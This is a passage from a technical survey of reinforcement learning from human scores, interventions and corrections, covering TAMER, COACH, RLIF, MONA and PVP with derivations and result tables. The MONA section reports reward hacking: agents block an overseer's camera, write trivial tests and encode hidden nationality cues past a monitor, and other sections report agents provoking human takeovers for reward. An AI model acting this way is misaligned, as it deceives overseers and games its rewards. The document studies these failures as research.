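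COACH does pass scores back over time, but more crudely. It assumes a fixed delay between an action and the person's reaction, which was six steps, or 0.2 seconds, for MacGlashan and colleagues' robot, and one step of just over a second in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019). It also keeps traces, like those in TD(λ), so one score can change the probability of several recent actions. For ordinary scores on the robot, an action one second earlier got about a fifth as much credit. For a special score of +4, the trace faded so slowly that an action a minute earlier still got more than four fifths as much. These traces cover only the agent's latest run, so they can't carry a score from that run to another that crosses its path.

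One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot with a camera in five behaviours, such as following a ball, and each took less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that had to be built up in stages, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. The difference comes from how each method treats a small score. Suppose that, after a burst of praise, TAMER predicts a score of 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. A single +1 for staying still pulls that prediction down towards 1, and once it drops below 3 the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of reversal on the real robot. COACH avoids it because any positive score makes the action more likely. However, the comparison was a demonstration by one expert trainer.

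An advantage also goes out of date as the agent's policy changes. A score from the first hour compares an action with what the agent did then, so COACH can't safely reuse it in the tenth hour. This problem is harder than the one PEBBLE solved by relabelling its replay buffer, because the person's standard has changed as well as the model's prediction. COACH also assumes that people judge the agent's current policy accurately, although they can only infer it from watching the agent.

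### Making interventions the reward

An intervention can be read as a judgment of one action, but it is also an event that a good driver avoids, like a crash, so it makes sense to pass the penalty for it back to the steps that led to it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called reinforcement learning via intervention feedback. The transition just before a person takes over gets a reward of −1, and every other transition gets 0. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then trains on all the transitions, including those from the person's own driving. The paper uses RLPD, an actor-critic method that combines earlier data with new experience.

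At ten steps a second and with γ at 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover one second later gets a value of about −0.9, if nothing else goes wrong. The agent therefore learns to avoid the unlabelled seconds before a takeover more than any other part of the drive. Without the −1, backups could instead pass the high value of the person's recovery back to the mistake that made it necessary.

Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An imitation method would learn to brake hard at that point, while RLIF can learn to avoid getting there. RLIF doesn't assume the person's actions are correct, so the agent can learn to drive better than the person. The agent also can't gain by repeating a loop of behaviour that earns praise, because the best possible return is 0. A reward of +1 for each human action would have no such ceiling, and rewards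 of that kind failed when Peng and colleagues tried them in Proxy Value Propagation.

All the information about the task is supposed to come from the timing of the interventions, so Luo and colleagues simulated two kinds of supervisor. One intervenes at random, with the same probability at every step. The other judges the agent with a reference value function, Q_ref. It intervenes with probability β, usually about 0.95, when

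Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. The margin δ sets how much worse the agent's action must be before the supervisor steps in. The supervisor's own driving is a separate policy and can be poor, like that of a passenger who recognises bad driving but can't drive.

This rule compares two actions, much like an advantage does. However, it compares the agent's action with a fixed expert's under a fixed value function, whereas COACH's trainer compares the agent's action with the agent's current behaviour. The same action in the same state therefore has the same chance of an intervention throughout training, and the label stays valid in a replay buffer. This would no longer hold if a real supervisor became stricter as the agent improved.

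The experiments covered a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a simulated hand that rotates a pen, each with a strong, a middling and a weak expert. The table gives average scores over the three experts, where 100 is the level of a reference expert.

| Task | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | Best DAgger variant | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 78 | 35 | 54 | 54 |
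| Walker | 104 | 67 | 67 | 44 |
| Hopper | 109 | 91 | 51 | 65 |

RLIF's lead over the DAgger variants was largest with weak experts. On the hopper task, with an expert at about 15% of the reference level, RLIF scored 108 and the best DAgger variant scored 25. With the strongest walker expert, a version of HG-DAgger with random interventions scored slightly higher than RLIF, 113 to 109.

The comparison with the DAgger variants was uneven because RLIF's value-based supervisor passed on more information about the task. It had a reference value function that could be far better than the expert's own policy, while the DAgger variants' supervisors intervened at random or when the agent's action differed enough from the expert's. RLIF also scored 91 on the hopper with randomly timed interventions, when the −1 contained no information about which actions were bad. Some of its performance must have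 come from elsewhere, perhaps from the initial data or the expert's actions in the replay buffer. On the pen task, however, RLIF with random timing did much worse than behaviour cloning, and less accurate reference value functions also made its policies worse.

Luo and colleagues also tested the method with a human operator and a real robot arm. Working from camera images, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, reaching 100% success after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds. People can therefore time their interventions well enough for the method to work, at least on short tasks where mistakes are easy to see.

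Their theory puts a limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one. If V\*, V_ref and V_exp are the values of the best policy, the reference policy and the expert's policy from the starting state, the limits are:

RLIF: shortfall ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: shortfall ≤ (V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from the expert's. For RLIF, it uses the rate of disagreement with the reference policy instead if that is higher. Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the reference policy 95 and the expert's 40. The first term is then 5 for RLIF and 60 for DAgger, so a supervisor's good judgement about when to intervene can make up for poor actions. The result assumes that the supervisor follows the value-based rule and that neither the reference policy nor the expert's policy would provoke avoidable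 interventions. A smaller limit on the shortfall doesn't guarantee a better policy on any particular task, even though Luo and colleagues give an example in which the limits are exact.

RLIF rewards the agent for avoiding interventions, which is not quite the same as driving well. A car that stands still in a safe place earns the maximum return if the supervisor never takes over, and so does a car that drives dangerously without the supervisor noticing.

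### Stopping the flow on purpose

Backups make this second problem worse. An agent that learns from later rewards can learn to prepare for them, for instance by first blocking the supervisor's view and then doing something the supervisor would have stopped. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking: an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, neither of which would be enough alone. Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, stops later rewards from flowing back. The agent chooses the action that maximises

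r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step in advance. In its mathematics this is close to TAMER, with γ at 0 and a human judgement that already contains the future. The work on TAMER and COACH supports part of the idea, since it found that people's feedback often includes foresight.

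Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings designed to allow reward hacking. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the second reward also influenced the test-writing, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not pass the second one back to the test-writing step. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

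In another setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty probably didn't cause the model to hide it. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, the model still used tone, apparently because it already tended not to mention nationality.

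In the last setting, an agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box. A far-sighted agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both, but the MONA agent did not. Farquhar and colleagues then added errors to the overseer's approval. Larger errors made the fully short-sighted agent less reliable at the task. Letting it look a few steps ahead restored good performance without hacking, but letting it look much further ahead brought the hacking back.

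In MONA, the approval must come from the overseer's prediction, not from what happens afterwards. In one variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The hacking returned because the summary-writer learned to send hidden information to the copy. An intervention in RLIF is also an outcome, so it couldn't serve as approval in MONA.

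MONA's drawback is that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

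### Which signals to back up

A Bellman backup suits a signal that leaves out the future, and people's scores often include it.

| Signal | Interpretation | Backed up? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for an action, in TAMER | Reward with γ at 0, or long-run value | No | The person has to guide every kind of step |
| Score for an action, in VI-TAMER | Reward | Yes | Loops of praise in tasks that end at a goal |
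| Score for an action, in COACH | Advantage over current behaviour | No, but traces credit recent actions | Old scores go out of date |
| Start of an intervention, in RLIF | Reward of −1 | Yes | Badly timed or missing interventions |
| Overseer's approval, in MONA | Predicted benefit to the future | No | Good plans that the overseer can't foresee |

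## How does Proxy Value Propagation spread human corrections?

RLIF turns the start of a takeover into a reward, from which the critic learns the values. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, needs no rewards and sets some of the values directly. During a takeover, the critic learns a Q-value of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action the agent would have taken. These labelled Q-values are called proxy values because they come from a person's correction rather than an estimate of future reward. Bellman backups then spread them to unlabelled driving states.

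### Two buffers and two losses

PVP stores transitions, without rewards, in two replay buffers. The novice buffer holds the steps on which the agent drove. The human buffer holds the steps of every takeover, each with the human's action and the agent's overridden action.

The critic minimises the sum of two losses. One uses only the human buffer. If a_h is the human action and a_n the overridden action in state s, this loss is

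(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

which is 0 when the two Q-values are exactly +1 and −1. The other is the squared TD error without its reward:

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′))²

It uses both buffers. The action a is the one the car carried out, which during a takeover is the human's. Q̂ is a slower-changing copy of the critic that keeps the target steadier. The actor trains as in TD3. For tasks with only a few possible actions, PVP builds on DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that needs no actor.

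Each training batch takes half its transitions from the human buffer and half from the agent's. In Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), the person supplied 1,200 of the 20,000 steps, so each human transition comes up about 16 times as often as each agent transition. Peng and colleagues added this rule because agents sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of a drive, even after the person had shown them how several times. Starting to move takes only a moment, so a single mixed buffer would contain few examples of it.

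The agent's policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. TD3's actor is already deterministic, and Peng and colleagues removed the random exploratory actions from DQN. Their participants had found it exhausting to watch and correct an agent whose actions varied at random.

### What the values settle on

A simplified calculation, which is not in the PVP paper, shows what values these losses produce. It assumes that the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, so values don't spread between similar entries. It also assumes that the two losses have equal weight and that the backup always uses the best next action.

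The labels are the only source of non-zero values. Without them, only the TD loss remains, and every value must equal γ times the best value in the next state. The only finite solution is zero everywhere, because the largest magnitude among the values can be no more than γ times itself.

On a step of human driving, the label pulls the value of the human action towards 1, and the backup pulls it towards γ times the next value. With equal weights, the loss is smallest at the average of the two:

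Q(s, a_h) = ½(1 + γQ(s′, a_h′))

Well inside a long takeover, successive steps have almost the same value, so Q = ½(1 + γQ), which gives

Q = 1/(2 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, as in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the value is 0.990. It hardly depends on the weights. If the label counted twice as much as the backup, the value would be 0.995.

The overridden action's value settles at −1 because the car never carried the action out, so no backup applies to it. An unlabelled action k steps before the takeover has value γᵏ/(2 − γ), discounted as in the corridor.

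| Action | Value with γ at 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Human action well inside a long takeover | 0.990 |
| Human action on the last step, if no label follows | 0.5 |
| Overridden action | −1 |
| Agent's action 1 step before the takeover | 0.980 |
| Agent's action 10 steps before | 0.895 |
| Agent's action 100 steps before | 0.362 |

These figures hold even for fairly short takeovers. The values rise from 0.5 at the last step to 0.75, 0.87 and 0.93 at the three steps before it, and by the seventh step from the end they are within 0.01 of the limit. At ten steps a second, seven steps take less than a second of driving.

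Some of these values are odd as measures of good driving. If the agent drives unaided to its destination, every step has a value of 0 in the table. The steps just before a takeover have values of almost 1, even though they may include the mistake that made the takeover necessary. In practice, a neural network also gives unaided driving some of the value of similar human driving, an effect the table leaves out.

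The calculation also assumes that the actor already prefers the human action. Early in training, the actor may still choose an action close to the overridden one, in which case TD3's backup carries a value near −1 to the steps before the takeover.

Another weakness of the −1 labels is that PVP also records them on every later step of the takeover, although the person objected to what the agent was doing when it began. In the driving tasks, the person can't see what the agent would have done on those later steps. If the agent would have chosen the same action as the person, that action gets both a +1 and a −1, which together pull its value towards 0.

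Another research group changed PVP's labels when using it as a baseline for robot arms in *OHP-RL* (2026). Its version labels only the first transition of each takeover, with a target of 0.1. The robot also received sparse task rewards, and the smaller, less frequent labels were meant to distort the critic less.

### Why the labels are not rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning would have difficulty using a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each overridden one, because a backup needs the next state, which is unknown for the overridden action. Peng and colleagues point out that the system can't try the action to find out, because the person may have stopped it for being dangerous.

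In a preliminary experiment that rewarded the agent with +1 for every step of human driving, it learned nothing useful, however much the person intervened. The agent collected the most reward by behaving badly enough to keep the person in control.

If the label were a reward added at each step, with γ at 0.99, a takeover that never ends would be worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100, while unaided driving would be worth 0, so the agent would have an incentive to seek takeovers. In PVP, the label is a target for the whole value, so the same takeover is worth 0.99, and a longer one adds almost nothing. PVP can also give the overridden action its −1, since a direct label doesn't require a next state.

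### Conservative Q-learning without rewards

PVP's loss for labelled states is closely related to conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more data. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) designed CQL to stop backups from relying on untried actions whose values the critic has overestimated. An offline agent can't correct these overestimates by trying the actions and finding out that they are worse than expected.

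CQL adds a term to the TD loss:

α × (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the actions in the data)

Minimising CQL's penalty lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the critic does not overestimate the policy's value if the penalty's weight, α, is large enough. On many of their benchmarks, CQL's policies earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods.

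Multiplying out PVP's loss for a labelled state gives

Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2 + 2(Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h))

The last term is the same as CQL's, with the overridden action in place of the policy's action and the human action in place of the action from the data. The two squares penalise large values of either sign and keep the labels at +1 and −1. CQL's guarantee doesn't carry over, because PVP has no rewards and therefore no true return for its values to stay below.

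The squares are the main difference between PVP's critic and that of its predecessor. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced HACO, which also learns from takeovers without rewards. Its critic minimises Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h) plus a TD loss, with no squares. In the simplified table, and ignoring a bonus that HACO gives for varied actions, the human action then has the value

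Q(s, a_h) = ½ + γQ(s′, a_h′)

This is the Bellman equation for a reward of ½ on every human step. In a long takeover, the value rises to 50 when γ is 0.99, while the value of an overridden action can fall without limit.

HACO therefore needs a separate way to stop the agent from provoking takeovers. A second critic predicts the future cost of interventions, and the actor is trained to keep that cost low. When Li and colleagues removed this part, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road to make the person take over, and it never reached its destination in tests without a person.

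The penalty applies only to the first step of a takeover and depends on how far the agent's action pointed away from the person's. With a fixed penalty of 1, the trained agent stayed at its starting point. Li and colleagues explain that people intervene a little late, when the agent may already be correcting its own mistake, and a fixed penalty would punish that correction. Each of these two ablations (tests of a method with one part removed or changed) was run only once.

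PVP has no second critic. Peng and colleagues say they made its changes to fix other problems with HACO: agents that jittered, forgot what they had learned, or failed to learn brief but important behaviour.

### Results in MetaDrive

The main experiment used the MetaDrive simulator, with 50 road scenes for training and 50 others for testing. The agent had to reach a destination through traffic, parked vehicles and other obstacles. A person supervised the training with a keyboard, and the trained agent then drove alone. The full 40,000 steps take about an hour, according to the README for the published code, metadriverse's *pvp*.

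| Method | Total steps | Human steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 0.857 |
| PVP with environment reward | 40,000 | 12,800 | 0.755 |
| PVP without the TD loss | 40,500 | 13,500 | 0.220 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 45,000 | 35,800 | 0.465 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 0.139 |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.073 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 0.045 |
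| TD3 with environment reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.70 |

Intervention Weighted Regression is a supervised method that gives extra weight to human interventions. It did much better than HG-DAgger but needed more than twice as many human steps as PVP.

The row without the TD loss is the most relevant to how corrections spread. The labels still set values during takeovers and the network still generalises to similar states, but the success rate fell from 0.857 to 0.220 with nearly as much human driving. This is good evidence that the TD loss matters, but weaker evidence that it matters by passing value back along the road, because the loss also limits the values the critic can give to unlabelled driving, which would otherwise be almost unconstrained.

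Adding the simulator's own reward didn't help. Peng and colleagues suggest that this reward may not match what people want. The scales are also mismatched, since a good drive earns a total reward of about 350, while the labels hold values at +1 and −1.

The success rate counts arrivals, including those after a crash. In tests, PVP agents had about 0.90 crashes per drive, compared with 0.47 for TD3 and 0.39 for the human driver. During training, PVP had 77 crashes and TD3 had 1,740, but TD3 trained for 25 times as long. PVP had 1.9 crashes per thousand training steps and TD3 had 1.7, so PVP's lower total comes from its shorter training.

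Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on how often the shared driving goes against the person's wishes during training. The expected discounted number of undesired actions is at most

(κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

where κ is the chance that the person lets an undesired action through, ε the chance that the person's own action is undesired, and ψ the share of steps with an intervention. If the person misses one undesired action in a thousand steps and never makes a mistake, the limit is 0.1 with γ at 0.99. The result doesn't cover what the agent does later on its own.

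### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Because human supervision is expensive, Peng and colleagues ran the methods that involve a person fewer times than the ordinary reinforcement learning baselines, which they ran five times each. PVP's success rate has a standard deviation of 0.04. Peng and colleagues give no spread for the two PVP ablations, HACO, HG-DAgger or Intervention Weighted Regression in MetaDrive, which suggests they ran each of these once. A gap as large as 0.857 to 0.220 is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 0.857 and 0.755 could be.

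They also tested the agent at several points in training and reported the best result. This overstates the performance someone would get by stopping at a fixed point, and it favours methods whose performance fluctuates.

HACO's low score needs particular caution. Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.83 for it in their own MetaDrive experiments, after 30,000 steps and about 8,300 human steps with a steering wheel, averaged over three runs. In Peng and colleagues' runs, the results depended on the control device:

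| Device | PVP | HACO |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 0.808 | 0.355 |
| Gamepad | 0.920 | 0.0 |
| Keyboard | 0.857 | 0.139 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the differences between devices to how people use them. On a gamepad, people tend to push the stick as far as it goes, and an unbounded critic keeps raising the value of these extreme actions. This may be why HACO did worst with the gamepad, but it doesn't explain why HACO did so much worse with a wheel than in its original experiments. PVP with a wheel was no more successful than HACO was in those original experiments, and it used more human steps.

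### Which parts matter in CARLA

In CARLA, a simulator of city driving, the agent saw a bird's-eye image of the road and the person used a steering wheel. Training and testing took place in the same town, so the results are weaker evidence of performance on new roads than those from MetaDrive. After 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them taken by the person, the PVP agent reached its destination in 73% of tests, compared with 60% for Intervention Weighted Regression, 47% for HG-DAgger and 40% for HACO. The TD3 agent never reached its destination, even after a million steps with the simulator's reward.

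Peng and colleagues then changed one part of PVP at a time.

| Version of PVP | Human steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6,600 | 0.73 |
| With environment reward | 4,400 | 0.467 |
| Without equal sampling | 2,800 | 0.33 |
| Without the novice buffer | 4,200 | 0.33 |
| With CQL's loss for the labels | 8,000 | 0.266 |
| With a stochastic policy | 12,300 | 0.20 |

Every change lowered the success rate, but the amount of human driving also changed. The version without equal sampling received less than half as much human driving as the full method, so the sampling rule may not account for the whole difference. The evidence is clearer for the versions with CQL's loss and a stochastic policy, because both did worse than the full method despite receiving more human driving. Again, only the full method has a reported spread.

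The version without the novice buffer threw away the agent's own driving and kept only the takeovers, so its result supports the idea that unlabelled transitions contain useful information. With CQL's loss, the Q-values grew much larger, and the critic barely distinguished the actions the car carried out from those the agent proposed. The stochastic agent often swerved suddenly towards a side road, and participants found it hard to react in time. But removing the randomness from HACO lowered its success rate from 0.40 to 0.20.

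### A video game and a grid of rooms

PVP needed the least human driving in GTA V. The agent trained on two scenes of roads with traffic and was tested on a third. It learned to drive in 20,000 steps and 16 minutes, while TD3 needed 300,000 steps for similar performance. The person drove for 1,200 steps, or about 40 seconds of game time at 30 steps per second. In MetaDrive, human driving took 14,600 steps, or about 24 minutes at ten steps per second.

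MiniGrid is a simple grid world. In the main task, the agent had to find a door, open it and reach a goal in the next room. PVP solved the task, while DQN with a reward for reaching the goal failed. The pace is slow enough for the person to see each action the agent proposes before it happens, and approve or replace it. The −1 therefore goes to an action that the person has seen and rejected.

The person also had to be consistent. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven area around itself and has no memory, so different situations can look identical to it. metadriverse advises the person to follow the same routine every time. The demonstrator always went anticlockwise around the room until they reached the door. If a person goes left in one round and right in the next, "left" can get +1 and then −1. The critic averages these labels and gives neither direction a higher value, although both would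 lead to the door.

### How the trainers rated it

Five college students aged 20 to 30 took part in the human experiments. All held a driving licence and had played video games. They practised until they had completed at least ten successful drives, then trained agents with the different methods in random order. Afterwards, they rated each method from 1 to 5 on how well the agent followed their intentions, how well it learned the task, and how relaxed they felt while training it.

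| Method | Compliance | Performance | Low stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

PVP had the highest average on all three questions. Its lead over Intervention Weighted Regression on stress, 4.7 to 4.5, means little with five raters. PVP's large lead over HACO on stress fits the complaints about jittery driving, because HACO's policy is stochastic.

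### Adding imitation on real robots

All of these experiments took place in simulators or games. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, tested a successor called PVP4Real on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. PVP4Real keeps PVP's critic losses and adds a behaviour cloning loss for the actor, which directly raises the probability of the human action in each takeover state. In PVP, the human action influences the actor only through the critic.

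In MetaDrive, a trained program replaced the person, which allowed eight runs per method. PVP4Real needed fewer interventions than PVP. On the real robots, each task took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision. Training finished within 15 minutes, including computing time.

In one task, the delivery robot used camera images to travel along a corridor while avoiding obstacles and people. PVP4Real succeeded in all 20 trials in an empty corridor, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 25%. With a person walking around the robot, PVP4Real succeeded in 90% of trials and behaviour cloning in 45%. In the other task, a robot had to follow a person at a distance of about four metres. The four-legged robot did this in every trial, including 20 in which the person turned sharply as soon as the trial began. Nobody had demonstrated that manoeuvre in training, and behaviour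 cloning failed every time.

PVP4Real did better than behaviour cloning with less human control. Behaviour cloning had about 2,000 steps of human demonstration, whereas PVP4Real's 2,000 steps also included the robot's own driving. But behaviour cloning was the only baseline on the robots, so the tests can't separate the effect of the TD loss from the effect of correcting the robot in situations it got itself into. HG-DAgger, which has no critic, would also have benefited from such corrections.

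### Copying a correction forward

PVP can't learn from what would have happened after an overridden action. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses this with a method called PPL, which predicts where the car would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if the agent kept repeating its current action. The person sees the predicted path as a line of dots and takes over if it leads to trouble.

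PPL then copies the correction to the first few predicted states. In each of them, it assumes that the person would still prefer the human action a_h to the agent's action a_n. The policy learns by minimising

−log σ(β log π(a_h|s̃) − β log π(a_n|s̃))

where s̃ is a predicted state, π gives the probability of an action, β is a small constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This raises the probability of the human action relative to the agent's. A behaviour cloning loss on the person's real driving completes the method. PPL has no critic and no backups. PVP passes a correction back to the states that led to the takeover, while PPL passes it forward to states that the takeover prevented.

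In MetaDrive, with human trainers and only 10,000 steps, PPL reached a success rate of 0.76 in 12 minutes, using 2,900 human steps. PVP reached 0.46 using 4,900 human steps. PPL therefore learned faster early on, which is consistent with PVP reaching 0.857 after 40,000 steps.

Seeing the predicted path might have helped the human trainers, so the experiments that used a program as the expert are a fairer test. In MetaDrive, the program used the same rule for taking over with every method.

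| Task | PPL: success rate (expert steps / total) | PVP: success rate (expert steps / total) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in MetaDrive | 0.80 (1,200 / 6,000) | 0.56 (2,500 / 10,000) |
| Wiping a table with a robot arm | 0.80 (200 / 2,000) | 0.58 (2,300 / 4,000) |
| Placing a metal ring on a peg | 0.51 (48,000 / 200,000) | 0.35 (49,000 / 200,000) |

PPL reduced expert steps most for table wiping and hardly at all for the ring task, where it improved only the success rate. The expert program succeeded in 83%, 84% and 60% of trials on the three tasks.

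The copied labels account for much of the gain in driving. The success rate after 10,000 steps was 0.81 for full PPL and 0.42 with behaviour cloning alone. With the preference loss alone it was 0.04, perhaps because the policy then lacked the real demonstrations that keep it close to the expert's driving.

Copying a correction too far ahead makes it wrong. A sharp left turn may be correct now but much too late half a second later. Labelling more predicted states covers more of the situations that the agent gets into but makes the labels less accurate, and Cai and colleagues prove a limit on the policy's shortfall that reflects this trade-off. In MetaDrive, the best results came from copying the correction to four predicted states, or 0.4 seconds ahead, and performance eventually fell when PPL copied it further. The prediction can be rough. A simple formula for the car's motion, which treated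 all other traffic as stationary, gave a success rate of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the full simulator. Cai and colleagues have not yet tried PPL on a real robot.

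## Why can maximising value end in copying the human?

An agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimated value copies a person only where the person's action has that value. The Bellman equation doesn't guarantee this, so the training method has to ensure it. PVP does so by labelling the human action +1 and the overridden action −1. Other methods reward only demonstrated behaviour, fit values that make the person's behaviour optimal, or lower the value of actions nobody has tried. These methods make different assumptions and fail in different situations.

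### Ranking the human action first

If training puts the human action above all others in a state, an agent that maximises value will take it there. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, used a margin loss for this purpose. Their method, DQfD, is a version of Q-learning that starts from recorded human play. For a state s with human action a_h, the margin loss is

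max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_h)

where m(a) is 0 for the human action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the human action has an estimate of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.5. The alternative plus its margin comes to 2.3, so the loss is 0.3, and training pushes the two estimates apart until the gap is 0.8. PVP's labels set the values themselves, whereas the margin loss sets only the gap, so a task reward can still determine how high both values are.

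DQfD needs the margin loss because it first trains on demonstrations alone, which leave most actions in each state untried. The value estimates for these actions are unreliable, and the loss keeps them below the estimate for the human's action, so backups use the value of the human's action.

The margin loss compares actions within one state, so it doesn't connect the values of successive states. DQfD therefore adds TD losses with one-step and ten-step returns. After this pre-training, the agent starts playing on its own. The demonstrations stay in its replay buffer permanently, and the margin loss applies only to them.

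A person played each of 42 Atari games three to 12 times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Over the first million steps of its own play, DQfD scored higher than a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In 31 games, DQfD started with higher scores than a network trained only to predict the person's actions. Hester and colleagues think the TD loss helped the agent generalise from the demonstrations. On Montezuma's Revenge and Qbert, removing the margin loss lowered early scores and slowed learning, and removing the ten-step returns reduced early scores nearly as much. Eleven of DQfD's scores were the best published for any comparable method at the time.

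The margin loss provides no guarantees in unlabelled states. It can also be slow when there are many actions, because the maximum selects only one competing action at a time. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter loss that lowers the values of all competing actions within the margin at once. This loss did considerably better than DQfD on many block-building tasks with sparse rewards.

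### Spreading a ranking to other states

DQfD's labels come from complete games a person played beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the margin loss to corrections of the agent's own play. In its method, ICoPro, a person looks at a recorded stretch of play, picks a state and names a better action. The agent also receives a proxy reward, a designer's rough approximation of the real goal.

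ICoPro repeats three phases. First, the agent plays and the person corrects it. The network then trains on the margin loss alone until it predicts a set share of the corrections. Finally, it also trains on one-step and multi-step TD losses with the proxy reward, which spread the corrected values to other states. The margin loss stays on so that the network keeps predicting the corrections.

The last phase also uses pseudo-labels. In each state without a correction, ICoPro takes the action that a slower-changing copy of the network rates highest and treats it as if a person had chosen it. These labels contain no new human judgement, but they keep the agent close to the policy it has just learned from the corrections. Jiang and colleagues expect the labels to improve as that policy improves.

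In most of the experiments, a trained program gave the corrections on at most 1% of the transitions. The table shows game scores with the larger of two correction budgets.

| Method | Boxing | Hero | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that gave the corrections | 66 | 26,900 | 2,910 |
| ICoPro | 62 | 23,300 | 2,360 |
| ICoPro without pseudo-labels | 48 | 17,800 | 1,840 |
| DQfD, adapted | 42 | 17,800 | 2,080 |
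| HG-DAgger, adapted | 25 | 13,300 | 2,070 |
| Behaviour cloning | 21 | 14,300 | 2,360 |
| Proxy reward only | 2 | 19,400 | 1,320 |
| PVP, adapted | 8 | 8,500 | 600 |

ICoPro came closest to the program on Boxing and Hero, but behaviour cloning did just as well on Alien. The comparison with HG-DAgger, which here used the margin loss without the last phase, suggests that the last phase helps. It doesn't show how much of the gain comes from spreading the corrections, because that phase also introduces the proxy reward.

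Jiang and colleagues attribute PVP's low scores to its fixed labels of +1 and −1, which can't adapt to different reward scales. That can't be the whole explanation, since the version in the table had no rewards. PVP also received far less human input than in the original PVP driving experiments.

### Returning to demonstrated states

An agent can copy the person even in a state without a label, if the only way to get reward is to return to states the person visited. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) builds on this idea. It gives a reward of +1 to every transition in the demonstrations and 0 to every transition from the agent's own experience, even if the agent did exactly what the person did. An off-policy algorithm then trains the agent on batches with equal numbers of both.

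In an invented example, a car on a circular track is either in the lane or on the verge, and can go straight or turn. A turn takes it from one to the other. The person demonstrated only driving straight in the lane. With γ at 0.9 and a backup that uses the best next action, the values are:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Straight | 1 | Lane | 10 |
| Lane | Turn | 0 | Verge | 8.1 |
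| Verge | Turn | 0 | Lane | 9 |
| Verge | Straight | 0 | Verge | 8.1 |

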